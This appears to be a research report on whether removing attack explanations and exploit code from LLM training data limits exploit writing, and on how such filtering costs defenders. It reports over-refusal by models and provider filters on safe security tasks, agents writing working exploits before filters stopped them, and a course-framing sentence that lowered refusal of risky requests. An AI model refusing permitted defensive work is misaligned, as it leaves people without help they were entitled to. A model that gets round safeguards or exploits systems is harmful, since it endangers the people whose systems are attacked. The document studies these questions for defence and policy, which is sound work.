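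| New flaws, with advisory | All three improve, and the no-security model catches up a good deal | All three recognize the flaw, but the full model still exploits the most | All three improve by about the same amount |
| After practice on security tasks | The explanations-only model learns as fast as the full model | The full model keeps most of its lead | Any differences between the models mostly disappear |

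The difference between the explanations-only and no-security models matters most for the filter. If the difference is large without an advisory in the prompt and small with one, removing explanations mainly hinders attackers who look for unknown flaws. Attackers who exploit announced flaws would lose little, because the advisory makes up for the missing training.

Cook and colleagues in effect ran a small version of this experiment. They compared reading with and without practice, and tested the model on procedures whose execution never appeared in its training data. But their functions were tiny, and the experiment included no equivalent of an explanation that describes a procedure's failure without giving the procedure. Models trained on filtered data are closer to the real case in size, but comparing against them isolates the effect of explanations only if the filter treated explanations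 and operational content separately.

The full version would be expensive because it requires training three models capable enough to exploit serious flaws. Smaller models would be cheaper, but the comparison would be uninformative if even the full model failed on nearly every flaw. The developer could also save money by training one no-security model and later fine-tuning copies of it on explanations or scripts. But the experiments on two-step questions show that models don't always use facts from late fine-tuning the way they use older knowledge, so a weak result might be due to the late training rather than the explanations.

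Even the no-security model would pick up some security lessons. Programmers explain flaws in code comments, bug reports and notes on their changes, and textbooks on memory management explain what happens when a program writes past the end of its memory. A filter strict enough to remove all of this would also remove material the model needs to learn to program competently. Leaving it in would make the explanations-only and no-security models more alike, so a small gap between their results would be hard to interpret.

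## What filtered training has removed and what it has left

A few groups have trained pairs of models, smaller than frontier models, with one model learning from ordinary text and the other from the same text with one subject removed, usually an area of biology or medicine. The filtered models knew much less about the missing subject and nearly as much about most others, but they could still use facts about the missing subject when the prompt included them. Only one of these experiments removed security text, and it didn't test whether the model could carry out attacks. The case for filtering attack explanations therefore depends on how far the biology results apply to security.

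### Removing a subject from the training text

The largest of these experiments concerns open-weight models, which developers publish in full so that anyone can download and retrain them. A developer can't recall such a model, and users can usually undo its safeguards within a few hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) therefore tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. They used the topics of WMDP-Bio as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. WMDP-Bio is a public multiple-choice test on virology, genetic engineering and related subjects.

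Their filter has two stages. A program first checks each document against a list of key terms, such as "pathogen", that a language model drew up from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 91% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the training data. A small language model then reads the rest and keeps those it judges harmless. The strong version skips this second stage and removes every document with two or more of the terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a shorter final phase with more specialist text. These must have included a good deal of harmless biology, since the researchers preferred removing too much to missing something.

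The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio, so a model can beat chance without knowing any biology. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder version of the test, the model rated each possible answer without seeing the others. The filtered models performed at chance on this version, and the researchers saw no decline in knowledge unrelated to biology.

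Filtering whole documents is imprecise for security text, because many writeups combine an explanation with exploit code. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filter individual tokens instead. They note that GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned basic French from occasional French phrases in English documents. Removing that French with a document filter would also remove a lot of English.

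Rathi and Radford chose medicine as the subject to remove and biology as a neighbouring subject to keep. To find examples of medical tokens, they used an existing language model's internal features that respond to medical content. They then trained a much smaller classifier on these examples and used it to mark medical tokens in the training data. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since a word like "virus" may belong to medicine or to computer security. In one version of the method, the marked tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces them in the input.

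The second version worked best. With it, the largest model, which had 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. With whole documents filtered, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filtered model scored near chance on two medical exams. When Rathi and Radford compared filters that reduced medical performance equally, the token filter reduced biology performance less. The filtered models could still repeat medical words from a question, but they rarely used them correctly, and one answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

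A token filter could in principle delete the exploit code from a security writeup and keep the prose around it. But the classifier looks for tokens that are *about* a subject, and Rathi and Radford acknowledge that these may not be the ones that most improve a model's ability. In a root-cause analysis, the tokens that help an attacker most may look like any other description of code. The method also depends on accurate labels. When the researchers swapped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter noticeably less effective. They could partly make up for a poor classifier by removing many more tokens, but this did some harm to everything else the model learned.

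### How much further training brings the subject back

Filtering the training data protects an open-weight model only if users can't easily teach the model what was removed. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models further on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the removed subject, which took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two graphics processors. The filtered models' knowledge of the subject stayed low, while safeguards added after training failed more than ten times sooner. Further training on encyclopaedia articles quickly undid some of those safeguards but left the filtered models no better at the removed subject.

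O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 steps as a large obstacle, because someone able to run 100 steps can run several thousand more for little extra money. They suspect that good training text is harder to get. The WMDP tests and their accompanying data sets cost more than $200,000, according to their creators. Text about cyberattacks is much easier to get, because advisories, writeups and proof-of-concept reports are free to read. An attacker who wanted to teach a filtered open-weight model about exploits would have to sort this material but wouldn't have to pay anyone to write it.

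A later experiment makes filtering look far weaker. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed the documents most related to medicine from their training data, cutting a fifth of all tokens. They then trained the filtered models on medical research papers and counted the tokens needed to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At one billion parameters, this took about 100,000 tokens, roughly a three-thousandth of what O'Brien and colleagues used. Glarou and Jaggi's own method, which also pushes the model to get worse at medical text at regular intervals during pretraining, raised the figure to about 2.1 million.

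The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers measured different things. A model can get better at predicting medical papers by learning their vocabulary and style, which doesn't take many papers. WMDP-Bio tests knowledge of particular facts, and a model that has never read a fact can't infer it from the style of other papers. An exploit either works or doesn't, so neither measure shows how much further training would restore a model's ability to produce a working one.

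Filtering may leave part of the ability in place. Glarou and Jaggi point out that a model can still learn about a subject from the text that a filter keeps, however carefully the developer chooses what to remove. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, likewise argue that safe text can support a task even when the text about that task is missing. They also dispute that the missing text explains how slowly the models in *Deep Ignorance* relearned their subject.

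### The same knowledge in the prompt

Attackers who use a model through a company's website can't retrain it freely, but they can paste text into the prompt. To test the effect of pasted text, O'Brien and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each of 1,000 biology paper abstracts. Each question was meant to be one that an expert could already answer and that a layperson would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. The models then answered the questions both without the abstracts ("closed-book") and with them ("open-book").

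The filtered models and the unfiltered model all did well on the open-book version, where the answer was in the abstract and the model only had to find it. Filtering had removed the facts but not the ability to read and understand a paragraph of science.

The researchers also tried circuit breaking, which retrains a finished model so that text on a chosen subject disrupts its internal processing. These models were less likely to answer correctly even when the prompt included the abstract, whether or not they had also been trained on filtered data. But no defence worked when the researchers both trained the models further on the subject and asked the open-book questions.

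O'Brien and colleagues see a reason not to worry too much about harmful information that a model finds by searching the web, since a person could find the same page without the model. This argument works when the answer is on the page, but it works less well for a cyberattack because a model can also do the work that an advisory leaves to its reader, as Claude Mythos Preview did in Anthropic's Windows tests.

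The open-book test is only a partial guide to attack explanations, because none of its questions required turning a description into a working exploit. The results suggest that a model trained without advisories could still understand one in its prompt, but how far it could get in reconstructing the exploit would depend on skills the test didn't measure.

### An experiment that included cybersecurity

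Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, did remove text about security and three other subjects. They wanted to let a developer offer some users a model that knows about a sensitive subject and other users one that doesn't. With filtering, the developer must train a separate model for each group. Their alternative, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), needs one training run.

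A language model consists of many layers, and each layer contains a block of weights that transforms the text's internal representation. GRAM keeps this block as a "core" and adds a small extra block, or module, for each sensitive subject. With four subjects, the output of the expanded block is

*h*_out = *E*₁(*h*_in) + *m*₂*E*₂(*h*_in) + … + *m*₅*E*₅(*h*_in),

where *E*₁ is the core, *E*₂ to *E*₅ are the modules, and each *m* is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. Ordinary text trains the core and, now and then, a randomly chosen module as well, so that the core works with or without modules. Virology papers always train the virology module and train the core only half the time. Most of what the model learns specifically about virology therefore ends up in the module, and the developer can later remove that knowledge by switching the module off.

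To judge how much a model had lost, Roland and colleagues compared it with an ordinary model trained on everything. They first recorded the ordinary model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, as training went on. If *L*(*s*) is its loss on a subject after *s* training steps, the compute ratio of another model on that subject is

CR = *L*⁻¹(ℓ) / *L*⁻¹(ℓ₀),

where ℓ is the other model's final loss and ℓ₀ is the ordinary model's. The numerator is the step at which the ordinary model was as good as the other model is now. A ratio of 1 means that the other model has lost nothing, and a ratio near 0 means that it predicts the subject hardly better than an untrained model.

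The first test used two million children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had their own modules. With only the module for stories about aliens switched on, the model had a compute ratio of 0.99 on those stories and 0.61 on stories about deadlines, whose module was off. The second ratio means the model predicted deadline stories as well as the ordinary model did after 61% of its training. A model trained on filtered data had a ratio of 0.65.

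These ratios look high for a removed topic because most of the words in a story about a deadline have nothing to do with deadlines. When given the opening of a story in which a boy had ten minutes left, a filtered model continued fluently with a holiday party and some baking but dropped the time pressure. The ratio also makes small differences in loss look large. Loss falls more and more slowly during training, so the last 39% of training may lower it by only a few per cent. If loss fell in proportion to *s*^−0.1, for example, a ratio of 0.61 would mean a loss about 5% higher than the ordinary model's.

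Rathi and Radford used a similar measure, and their 7,000-fold slowdown corresponds to a ratio of about 0.00014. The gap between the two studies doesn't show that token filtering is thousands of times better, because Rathi and Radford deleted everything except medical tokens from their test text, so fluency in ordinary English counted for little. They also searched all their training data for medical content, whereas Roland and colleagues assigned each whole data source to one subject.

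For the realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on about 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM kept and lost nearly the same knowledge as separately filtered models, using a fifth of the training computation. The researchers then briefly trained each model on the removed subjects, with about half a million tokens each. A model that had only "unlearned" the knowledge after training recovered most of it, but the filtered models and GRAM recovered much less.

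Roland and colleagues also trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and left in only one of the four subjects, virology. In larger models, filtering and GRAM removed a larger share of what an ordinary model would have learned about the other three subjects, while the loss on general text stayed small. The researchers suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which it can get from any text, and that larger models learn more that is specific to a subject. Rathi and Radford found the same trend with medicine. This is encouraging for filtering, though Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and 5 billion parameters is still small.

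The cybersecurity part of the experiment is a long way from attack explanations:

- The security text consisted of academic papers on security and cryptography, networking and operating systems. The sentence that the researchers chose to illustrate the subject defines how often an attack makes a machine-learning model misclassify something. It has nothing to do with breaking into a computer.
- The core data contained 2.4 billion tokens of code in languages other than Lisp, about 60 times as much as the security papers. The core also included educational web pages, and any security explanations on those pages stayed in.
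- The main results average cybersecurity with the other removed subjects, so an unusually weak effect on security could be hard to see.
- The researchers measured only how well the models predicted text. A model could become much worse at predicting security papers and remain just as good at finding the faulty line in a program.

Roland and colleagues acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate a dangerous ability cleanly from a useful one if the two overlap substantially. They avoided most of this difficulty in their experiment by treating all general programming as harmless.

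### From biology to security

None of the four filtering experiments measured exploit writing.

| Experiment | What the researchers removed | Largest model (parameters) | How they measured the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Biology related to weapons | 6.9 billion | Factual questions |
| Rathi and Radford | Medicine | 1.8 billion | Text prediction, exam questions and written answers |
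| Roland and colleagues | Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | 5 billion | Text prediction |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | 1 billion | Text prediction and the probability of correct exam answers |

Models of this size would probably have failed at serious exploits with or without the filter. Even Claude Opus 4.5, a far more capable model, wrote no working exploit in Anthropic's Firefox tests. Direct evidence would require something like the experiment with three models, on a much larger scale.

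In the meantime, the best way to judge how far the biology results carry over is to understand why filtering worked there. Other researchers had found that models trained on text without toxic content were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour than models that had seen it. To explain the difference, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge, such as scientific or engineering facts, which a model can get only from a small part of its training data. They don't expect it to work for what they call propensities, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, because a model needs no precise knowledge to show them.

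Writing exploits takes both precise knowledge and general programming skill. The knowledge includes, for instance, how a rarely discussed technique turns a certain kind of memory error into control of a program. If only a few dozen writeups describe the technique, filtering them out should work about as well as it did for facts about viruses. The same goes for the details of a particular CVE. But tracing an input through unfamiliar code is a general skill that a model can learn from millions of ordinary programs. If that skill draws on as many documents as the mathematical reasoning that Ruis and colleagues studied, a filter would have to remove a large part of the programming text to have much effect, and that would ruin the model for its main commercial use.

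Filtering worsens a model's performance on nearby subjects even when the filter targets something narrower than programming. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model, loss on the correct answers to medical questions rose by 1.27. It rose by 0.44 for biology, which the researchers wanted to keep, and by only 0.03 for general knowledge. The subjects closest to exploit writing are debugging and code review, which defenders need most.

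An attacker's model with a copy of a vulnerable program can also make up for missing knowledge by testing its guesses, which takes seconds. In biology, a model that never learned how a virus behaves can't find out by reasoning alone, and somebody would have to run a laboratory experiment. The biology models answered questions without tools, so the tests couldn't show how much a filtered model might recover by experimenting.

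Even finding the relevant documents would be harder. Few texts outside biology and medicine use words such as "pathogen", but "injection", "privilege" and "overflow" are everyday words in programming, and "overflow" is also a layout setting in web design. A word list long enough to catch most attack explanations would also catch an enormous amount of harmless technical text. A classifier that considers context would do better, but a root-cause analysis of a security flaw and an ordinary bug report can differ in little more than whether an outsider can trigger the bug.

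Some evidence supports the other side. Models trained to repair software did poorly on CyberGym, which suggests that attacking takes more than programming skill, and a model could learn part of the rest by reading about attacks. The scaling results also suggest that a larger model loses more from the same filter. But Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that the filter misses or a few more in its prompt. Carlini and colleagues attribute Mythos Preview's skill to general improvements, which would also help a model need less text.

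Filtering attack explanations out of training data would probably remove some of a model's knowledge of uncommon techniques but little of its skill at working out an attack on a program it can run. Losing that knowledge could still matter for a moderately capable model, which may need to have read about a method before it can use it.

The filter could leave defenders with a model that has only general knowledge of security. Rathi and Radford found that the internal representations of their filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical text nearly as well as those of an unfiltered model, but were worse at distinguishing neurology papers from infectious disease papers. A similar result in security would be a model that can recognize that a log entry or report is about an attack, but can't identify which kind.

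### What developers say about their own filters

Rathi and Radford write that most leading developers do at least basic safety filtering of their training data. O'Brien and colleagues found that by 2025 several, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had publicly mentioned removing harmful content. None gave precise details of what they had removed, how they had found it, how much there was or how they had checked that the filter worked.

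Without those details, readers can learn little about how a developer treated attack explanations from its statement that it filters harmful content. The developer might have removed exploit scripts and kept every root-cause analysis, or removed both, or filtered only text about biological and chemical weapons. To make such a statement useful, the developer would have to report separately how much code and how much explanatory text it removed, and measure how much the filter changed the model's ability to write exploits.

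## How to filter when defenders need the explanations

A developer who wants to keep exploits out of a model without making it useless to defenders has at least five options:

- Full removal: filter out all text about attacks, including the explanations.
- Code removal: filter out operational content and keep the explanations.
- Restricted access: train on everything, then limit who can use the model and for what.
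- A separable module: store security knowledge in a part of the model that the developer can switch off, as in GRAM, the method that Roland and colleagues tested.
- A controlled database: train without the security text, and let the model look it up only when it works for a trusted user. O'Brien and colleagues propose this in a footnote.

How much each design prevents depends on where a model's attacking skill comes from, which is what the three answers disagree about.

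| Design | If the explanation is enough | If it leaves out the hard part | If the ability comes from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full removal | Makes the model much worse at attacking new flaws | Prevents hardly more than code removal | Prevents recall of known exploits and little else |
| Code removal | Prevents recall, but the model can rebuild exploits | Keeps the hard part from the model | Prevents recall and little else |
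| Restricted access | Stops the misuse that the controls catch | The same | The same |
| Separable module | Works like full removal while the module is off | Prevents hardly more than code removal | Prevents little, because the skill is in the core |
| Controlled database | Works like full removal for users without access | Prevents hardly more than code removal | Prevents little, with or without access |

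Removing both explanations and exploit code hurts defenders much more than removing only the code, and it prevents much more misuse only if explanations are enough for a model to build exploits. Restricted access is the only design that works equally well whether or not a model can do this, because it doesn't depend on how the model learned to attack.

### What a document filter throws away

An invented example shows how much explanatory material defenders can lose when a filter removes whole documents. A developer has 1,000,000 security documents, of which 700,000 are explanations, 200,000 mix explanation with exploit code, and 100,000 are mainly code. The developer wants to remove only the code. The filter removes 95% of the documents that contain code and wrongly removes 4% of the rest.

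| Type of document | Total | Removed | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation only | 700,000 | 28,000 | 672,000 |
| Explanation mixed with code | 200,000 | 190,000 | 10,000 |
| Mainly code | 100,000 | 95,000 | 5,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 313,000 | 687,000 |

The filter removes 285,000 documents with code and leaves 15,000. It also removes 28,000 pure explanations by mistake, along with the explanations in 190,000 mixed documents. Defenders therefore lose 218,000 of the 900,000 explanations, or 24%. A better document filter would hardly help, because even a perfect one would remove all 200,000 mixed documents.

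Defenders would lose far fewer explanations if the filter removed passages instead of whole documents. Suppose a passage filter cuts the code from 95% of the documents that contain it and wrongly cuts the explanation from 4% of those that have one. Defenders then lose 36,000 explanations instead of 218,000, while the same 15,000 documents keep their code. With full removal that caught 95% of everything, they would lose 855,000.

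The mixed documents are probably also worth more to defenders than their number suggests, since they include most of the full technical writeups.

The example leaves out the rest of the training data, which the filter also has to check. If there were a billion other documents and the filter wrongly removed one in a thousand, the developer would lose another million, many of them ordinary bug reports. A second check reduces this kind of loss. In O'Brien and colleagues' work, it nearly halved the share of documents removed from the final phase of training, to 4.96%.

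A developer doesn't need people to mark every passage. Rathi and Radford's token classifiers filtered only slightly worse when trained on labels for whole sentences or documents.

Rathi and Radford point out that a model may still learn something from the context about exploit code left in its input. Replacing the code with a placeholder is safer, but the surrounding prose will then sometimes refer to the missing code.

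### Where an explanation turns into an exploit

Both code removal and passage filtering need labels that say which text is operational, and even experts disagree about how close a piece of security work is to an attack. Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues (2026), in *CyberDualEval*, built a test of 430 tasks based on known flaws and security competitions. Each task has three parts: analysing the flaw, writing a PoC and writing an exploit. Three security experts scored how much a minimal PoC for each task would help an attacker:

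- Level 1: it shows only that an attacker can reach the flaw.
- Level 2: it gives the attacker a limited effect, such as overwriting a small piece of memory.
- Level 3: it gives the attacker a reusable tool, such as the ability to write to any memory address.
- Level 4: it achieves the attacker's goal, or needs only trivial changes to do so.

Pairs of experts scoring PoCs chose the same level 52.5% of the time and agreed on whether a PoC belonged in the lower or upper half of the scale 82.4% of the time. Prose might be easier or harder to classify than PoCs, but a filter trained on expert labels will inherit disagreements like these.

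The scale seems to measure something real. Saebo and colleagues asked two open-weight models to write exploits with and without a working PoC. A level 4 PoC raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's successes from 15 to 26 of 27 tasks, and MiMo V2.6 Pro's from 21 to 26. A level 3 PoC raised DeepSeek's from 14 to 17 of 24 tasks, and MiMo's from 11 to 18. The researchers saw a jump in usefulness to attackers between levels 2 and 3.

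A developer might therefore keep PoCs that only cause a crash, which defenders use to test patches, and remove the more powerful ones. But the developer would have to make this cutoff stricter as models improve, since Claude Mythos Preview could already turn many crashes into working exploits.

Some labels will also be missing, because no developer can check every document. Roland and colleagues tested this by labelling only half of their training data. An ordinary filter can remove only labelled text, so it treated the unlabelled text on virology, cybersecurity and the other sensitive subjects as harmless. The filtered models had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.60 for GRAM, where lower means better removal.

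GRAM probably did better because of how it handles unlabelled text, which trains the core and all the modules together. The labelled documents have already begun to specialize the virology module, so an unlabelled virology paper mostly changes that module and not the core. Roland and colleagues saw this effect in earlier research but haven't confirmed that it explains their result.

Their test covered missing labels but not wrong ones. If a classifier labels an exploit writeup as ordinary text, GRAM trains the core on it, and switching off the security module won't remove what the core has learned. A developer using GRAM should probably leave doubtful documents unlabelled. A real classifier would also tend to miss the same kinds of document, such as root-cause analyses that read like bug reports. The module would then have few labelled examples of those kinds to specialize on, and GRAM's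 advantage might shrink.

### How much defenders lose

No published experiment seems to have removed attack explanations from a model's training data and then measured how well the model reviews code, sorts vulnerability reports or investigates incidents, so it is unknown how much worse the model would do at these tasks. Explanations probably help a model most with recognizing flaws, so removing them all would likely weaken the skill that defenders need.

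Attempts to make finished models refuse dangerous questions provide some indirect evidence. In *Mark, Don't Erase*, Lee, Han and Yun (2026) trained models to refuse questions about hazardous biology, then tested them on harmless questions about related topics. A 14-billion-parameter model trained only to refuse also refused 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, and its average score on biology, virology and non-scientific subjects fell from 79.7% to 47.9%.

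The researchers' own method keeps the hazardous knowledge in the model. During further training, they put a marker before hazardous sentences. They trained the model to answer hazardous questions when the marker was present and to refuse them when it wasn't, and users never get the marker. This model refused 33 of the virology questions and scored 74.2%, while its accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 79.2% to 17.9%. Lee and colleagues report a similar advantage over other methods when they applied theirs to cybersecurity.

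They also varied how many of the marked answers were correct. Models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to refuse more selectively, although the correlation across 24 runs was moderate (0.54). If this also holds for security, a model without attack knowledge may be worse at telling a defender's question from an attacker's. Defenders would then get less information from the model and more refusals.

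After training to refuse medical questions, Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered one, and refused hardly any more harmless requests. The document-filtered model refused harmless requests nearly as often as medical ones. So token filtering may avoid the needless refusals that document filtering causes. But medicine is easier to separate from other topics than attack is from defence, because attackers and defenders ask about the same flaws in the same words.

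### Keeping everything and restricting access

In principle, approved defenders lose nothing if a developer trains a model on everything and controls who can use it. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack (2026)* argues for a version of this, in which researchers develop AI with offensive skills only in secure, well-governed environments and use it to strengthen defences. The stated concern is that defenders who avoid such research will be unprepared for attackers who pursue it.

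The controls on current models also stop a lot of defensive work. Saebo and colleagues tested seven models available only through their developers' services. They counted all 430 analysis tasks and the 157 PoC tasks at levels 1 and 2 as safe. Five of the seven models refused every risky request, but they also refused between 28% and 62% of the safe ones.

These figures combine models that behaved very differently. GPT-6 Astra refused every PoC request but only five of the 430 analysis requests, so a defender could still use it to find and explain flaws. Claude Opus 5.5 also refused every PoC request, and its overall refusal rate implies that it refused about half of the analysis requests too. It succeeded on 78.1% of the safe requests it helped with, so its refusals kept defenders from using a capable assistant.

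The providers' filters, not the models, produced 99.5% of the refusals, so a provider could loosen the filters for approved customers without retraining a model. Deciding whom to approve is hard because what users say about themselves is poor evidence. When the researchers added a sentence presenting the request as part of a course, GPT-5.6 Terra's refusal rate for risky requests fell from 54.5% to 20.8%. The same sentence made Opus 5.5 help with fewer safe requests. Approval would have to depend on evidence that is harder to fake, such as a verified employer or proof that the user maintains the software.

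Defenders can't always wait for approval. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, Hugging Face found that frontier models refused to help with critical parts of the response. It switched to open-weight models that it ran itself, according to Saebo and colleagues. Attackers can also use open-weight models. The three in the test rarely refused anything, and succeeded on 59% to 64% of the risky tasks that the researchers could check. As such models improve, a developer will prevent less harm by restricting its own.

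Rathi and Radford suggest offering a filtered model to the public and a complete one to trusted users. They think the developer could make the complete model by training the filtered one further on the missing text, instead of starting from scratch. They expect this to be reasonably cheap for a developer but still expensive for an attacker.

### Modules and databases

A separable module offers much the same choice with a single model. The developer switches the security module on for an incident response team and off for everyone else. Roland and colleagues found that several modules could be on at once without making the model worse at any of their subjects, although they had never trained it with all the modules on. A team protecting a virology laboratory could therefore use the security and virology modules together.

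Approved defenders would lose little with this design, but other users, including small organizations that never apply, would lose access to whatever the module contains. The core also keeps general programming skill, which may be most of what an attacker needs. And Roland and colleagues don't know whether the separation survives the training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. If that training includes practice on security tasks, the core might acquire the skills the developer had tried to confine to the module.

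A filtered model can still use text in its prompt, and the controlled database makes use of this weakness. The provider could add a new root-cause analysis the day it arrives, or withdraw one, without retraining the model. The provider could also record who looked up what.

The proposal is a few sentences in a footnote, and nobody seems to have tested it for security. It should work best for questions with answers that someone can look up, such as which versions a flaw affects or how a known technique works, and less well for code review. To find the right explanation, the model must first suspect a certain kind of flaw, and a model that has never read about that kind may not know what to search for. A search tool that compares the new code with code in the database could help, but it would itself need to recognize similar flaws in different programs.

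The database also protects only information that attackers can't get elsewhere, so it makes more sense for unpublished analyses, and for details a vendor is withholding while users install a patch, than for published advisories.

### Advisories that arrive after training

A training filter cannot remove an advisory that appears after training. Once an agent downloads the Quillbarrow Desk advisory, or its user pastes it into the prompt, the model can start looking for the unchecked function with only general reading and programming skill.

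The developer therefore needs controls that work while someone is using the model, and each has a cost for defenders:

- A classifier can check requests and answers, and block a request to turn an advisory into an exploit. But a defender who wants to test a patch may send the same request.
- A monitor can read the model's written reasoning. Rathi and Radford expect this to work better on a filtered model, because it has to work out in writing what another model would already know.
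- The service can watch what an agent does with its tools, for instance whether it attacks a test copy or somebody else's server. This says more about the user's purpose than the advisory does.
- Circuit breaking can work even when the text is in the prompt, but it would also stop the model from explaining the advisory to an administrator who has to decide whether to install the patch tonight.

A filter can also act too late. In 12 runs that ended in a refusal, Saebo and colleagues still found a working PoC or exploit in the agent's workspace. The filters on Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Terra had stopped these runs only after the agent had done the work. Opus 4.8 processed about 247,000 tokens on average before a refusal. GPT-6 Astra nearly always refused immediately, which prevents this but bases the decision on the request alone. A service that stops agents partway through also has to delete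 or withhold their files.

### When the weights are public

Full removal and code removal both work for open-weight models, because the model never trains on the removed text. A module also works if the developer deletes it before release. But defenders who download the model lose the same knowledge as everyone else, and the developer cannot restore it for them alone.

Developers can't restrict access to a model that anyone can download. Lee and colleagues' marker fails for the same reason, and they don't claim that it protects against attackers who have the weights. The owner of a controlled database can keep its contents private, but users of an open-weight model can connect it to their own collection. They can also leave out classifiers and monitors, and undo circuit breaking with further training.

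It is also uncertain how much lasting protection filtering gives. Rosati and colleagues rewrote some weights of a model from *Deep Ignorance* without changing its outputs or training data. It then relearned the removed subject more slowly than a model that had been slower before the change. How quickly a model relearns therefore depends partly on how its weights are arranged, so slow relearning doesn't prove that the filter removed the necessary knowledge. A developer who wants to rely on filtering for an open-weight model should test the filtered model with several kinds of further training and check whether it can then write working exploits.

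### Which findings favour which design

The experiment with a full, an explanations-only and a no-security model would show which design to prefer.

If the explanations-only model exploits new flaws nearly as well as the full model, and far better than the no-security model, removing code would achieve little. A company that runs the model on its own service would do best to use a separable module, or to offer a filtered version to the public and a complete one to approved defenders. For an open-weight model, only full removal or deleting the module would reduce the risk, and the developer would have to weigh that benefit against the harm to everyone who uses the model for defence.

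If the explanations help the model recognize flaws but hardly help it exploit them, while exploit code clearly helps it exploit them, removing the code is the better choice for both kinds of model. The developer should then remove the code passages rather than whole documents, since most of the loss in the invented example came from discarding documents that contain both code and explanations.

If all three models exploit about the same number of flaws, filtering explanations would only harm defenders. The developer should keep the explanations and work on access controls, monitoring and faster patching instead. If the weights will be public, none of the five designs would help much in this case, and the developer would be left to decide whether to release a model with that level of skill.

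Two further measurements could change the choice. If classifiers miss a large share of the relevant text, a module is better than an ordinary filter, provided that GRAM's advantage with missing labels holds for larger models and for working exploits. If the no-security model defends as well as the others once it can look up explanations, a controlled database would give approved defenders nearly everything they need. But if that model still overlooks flaws in unfamiliar code, defenders would need a model trained on the explanations.
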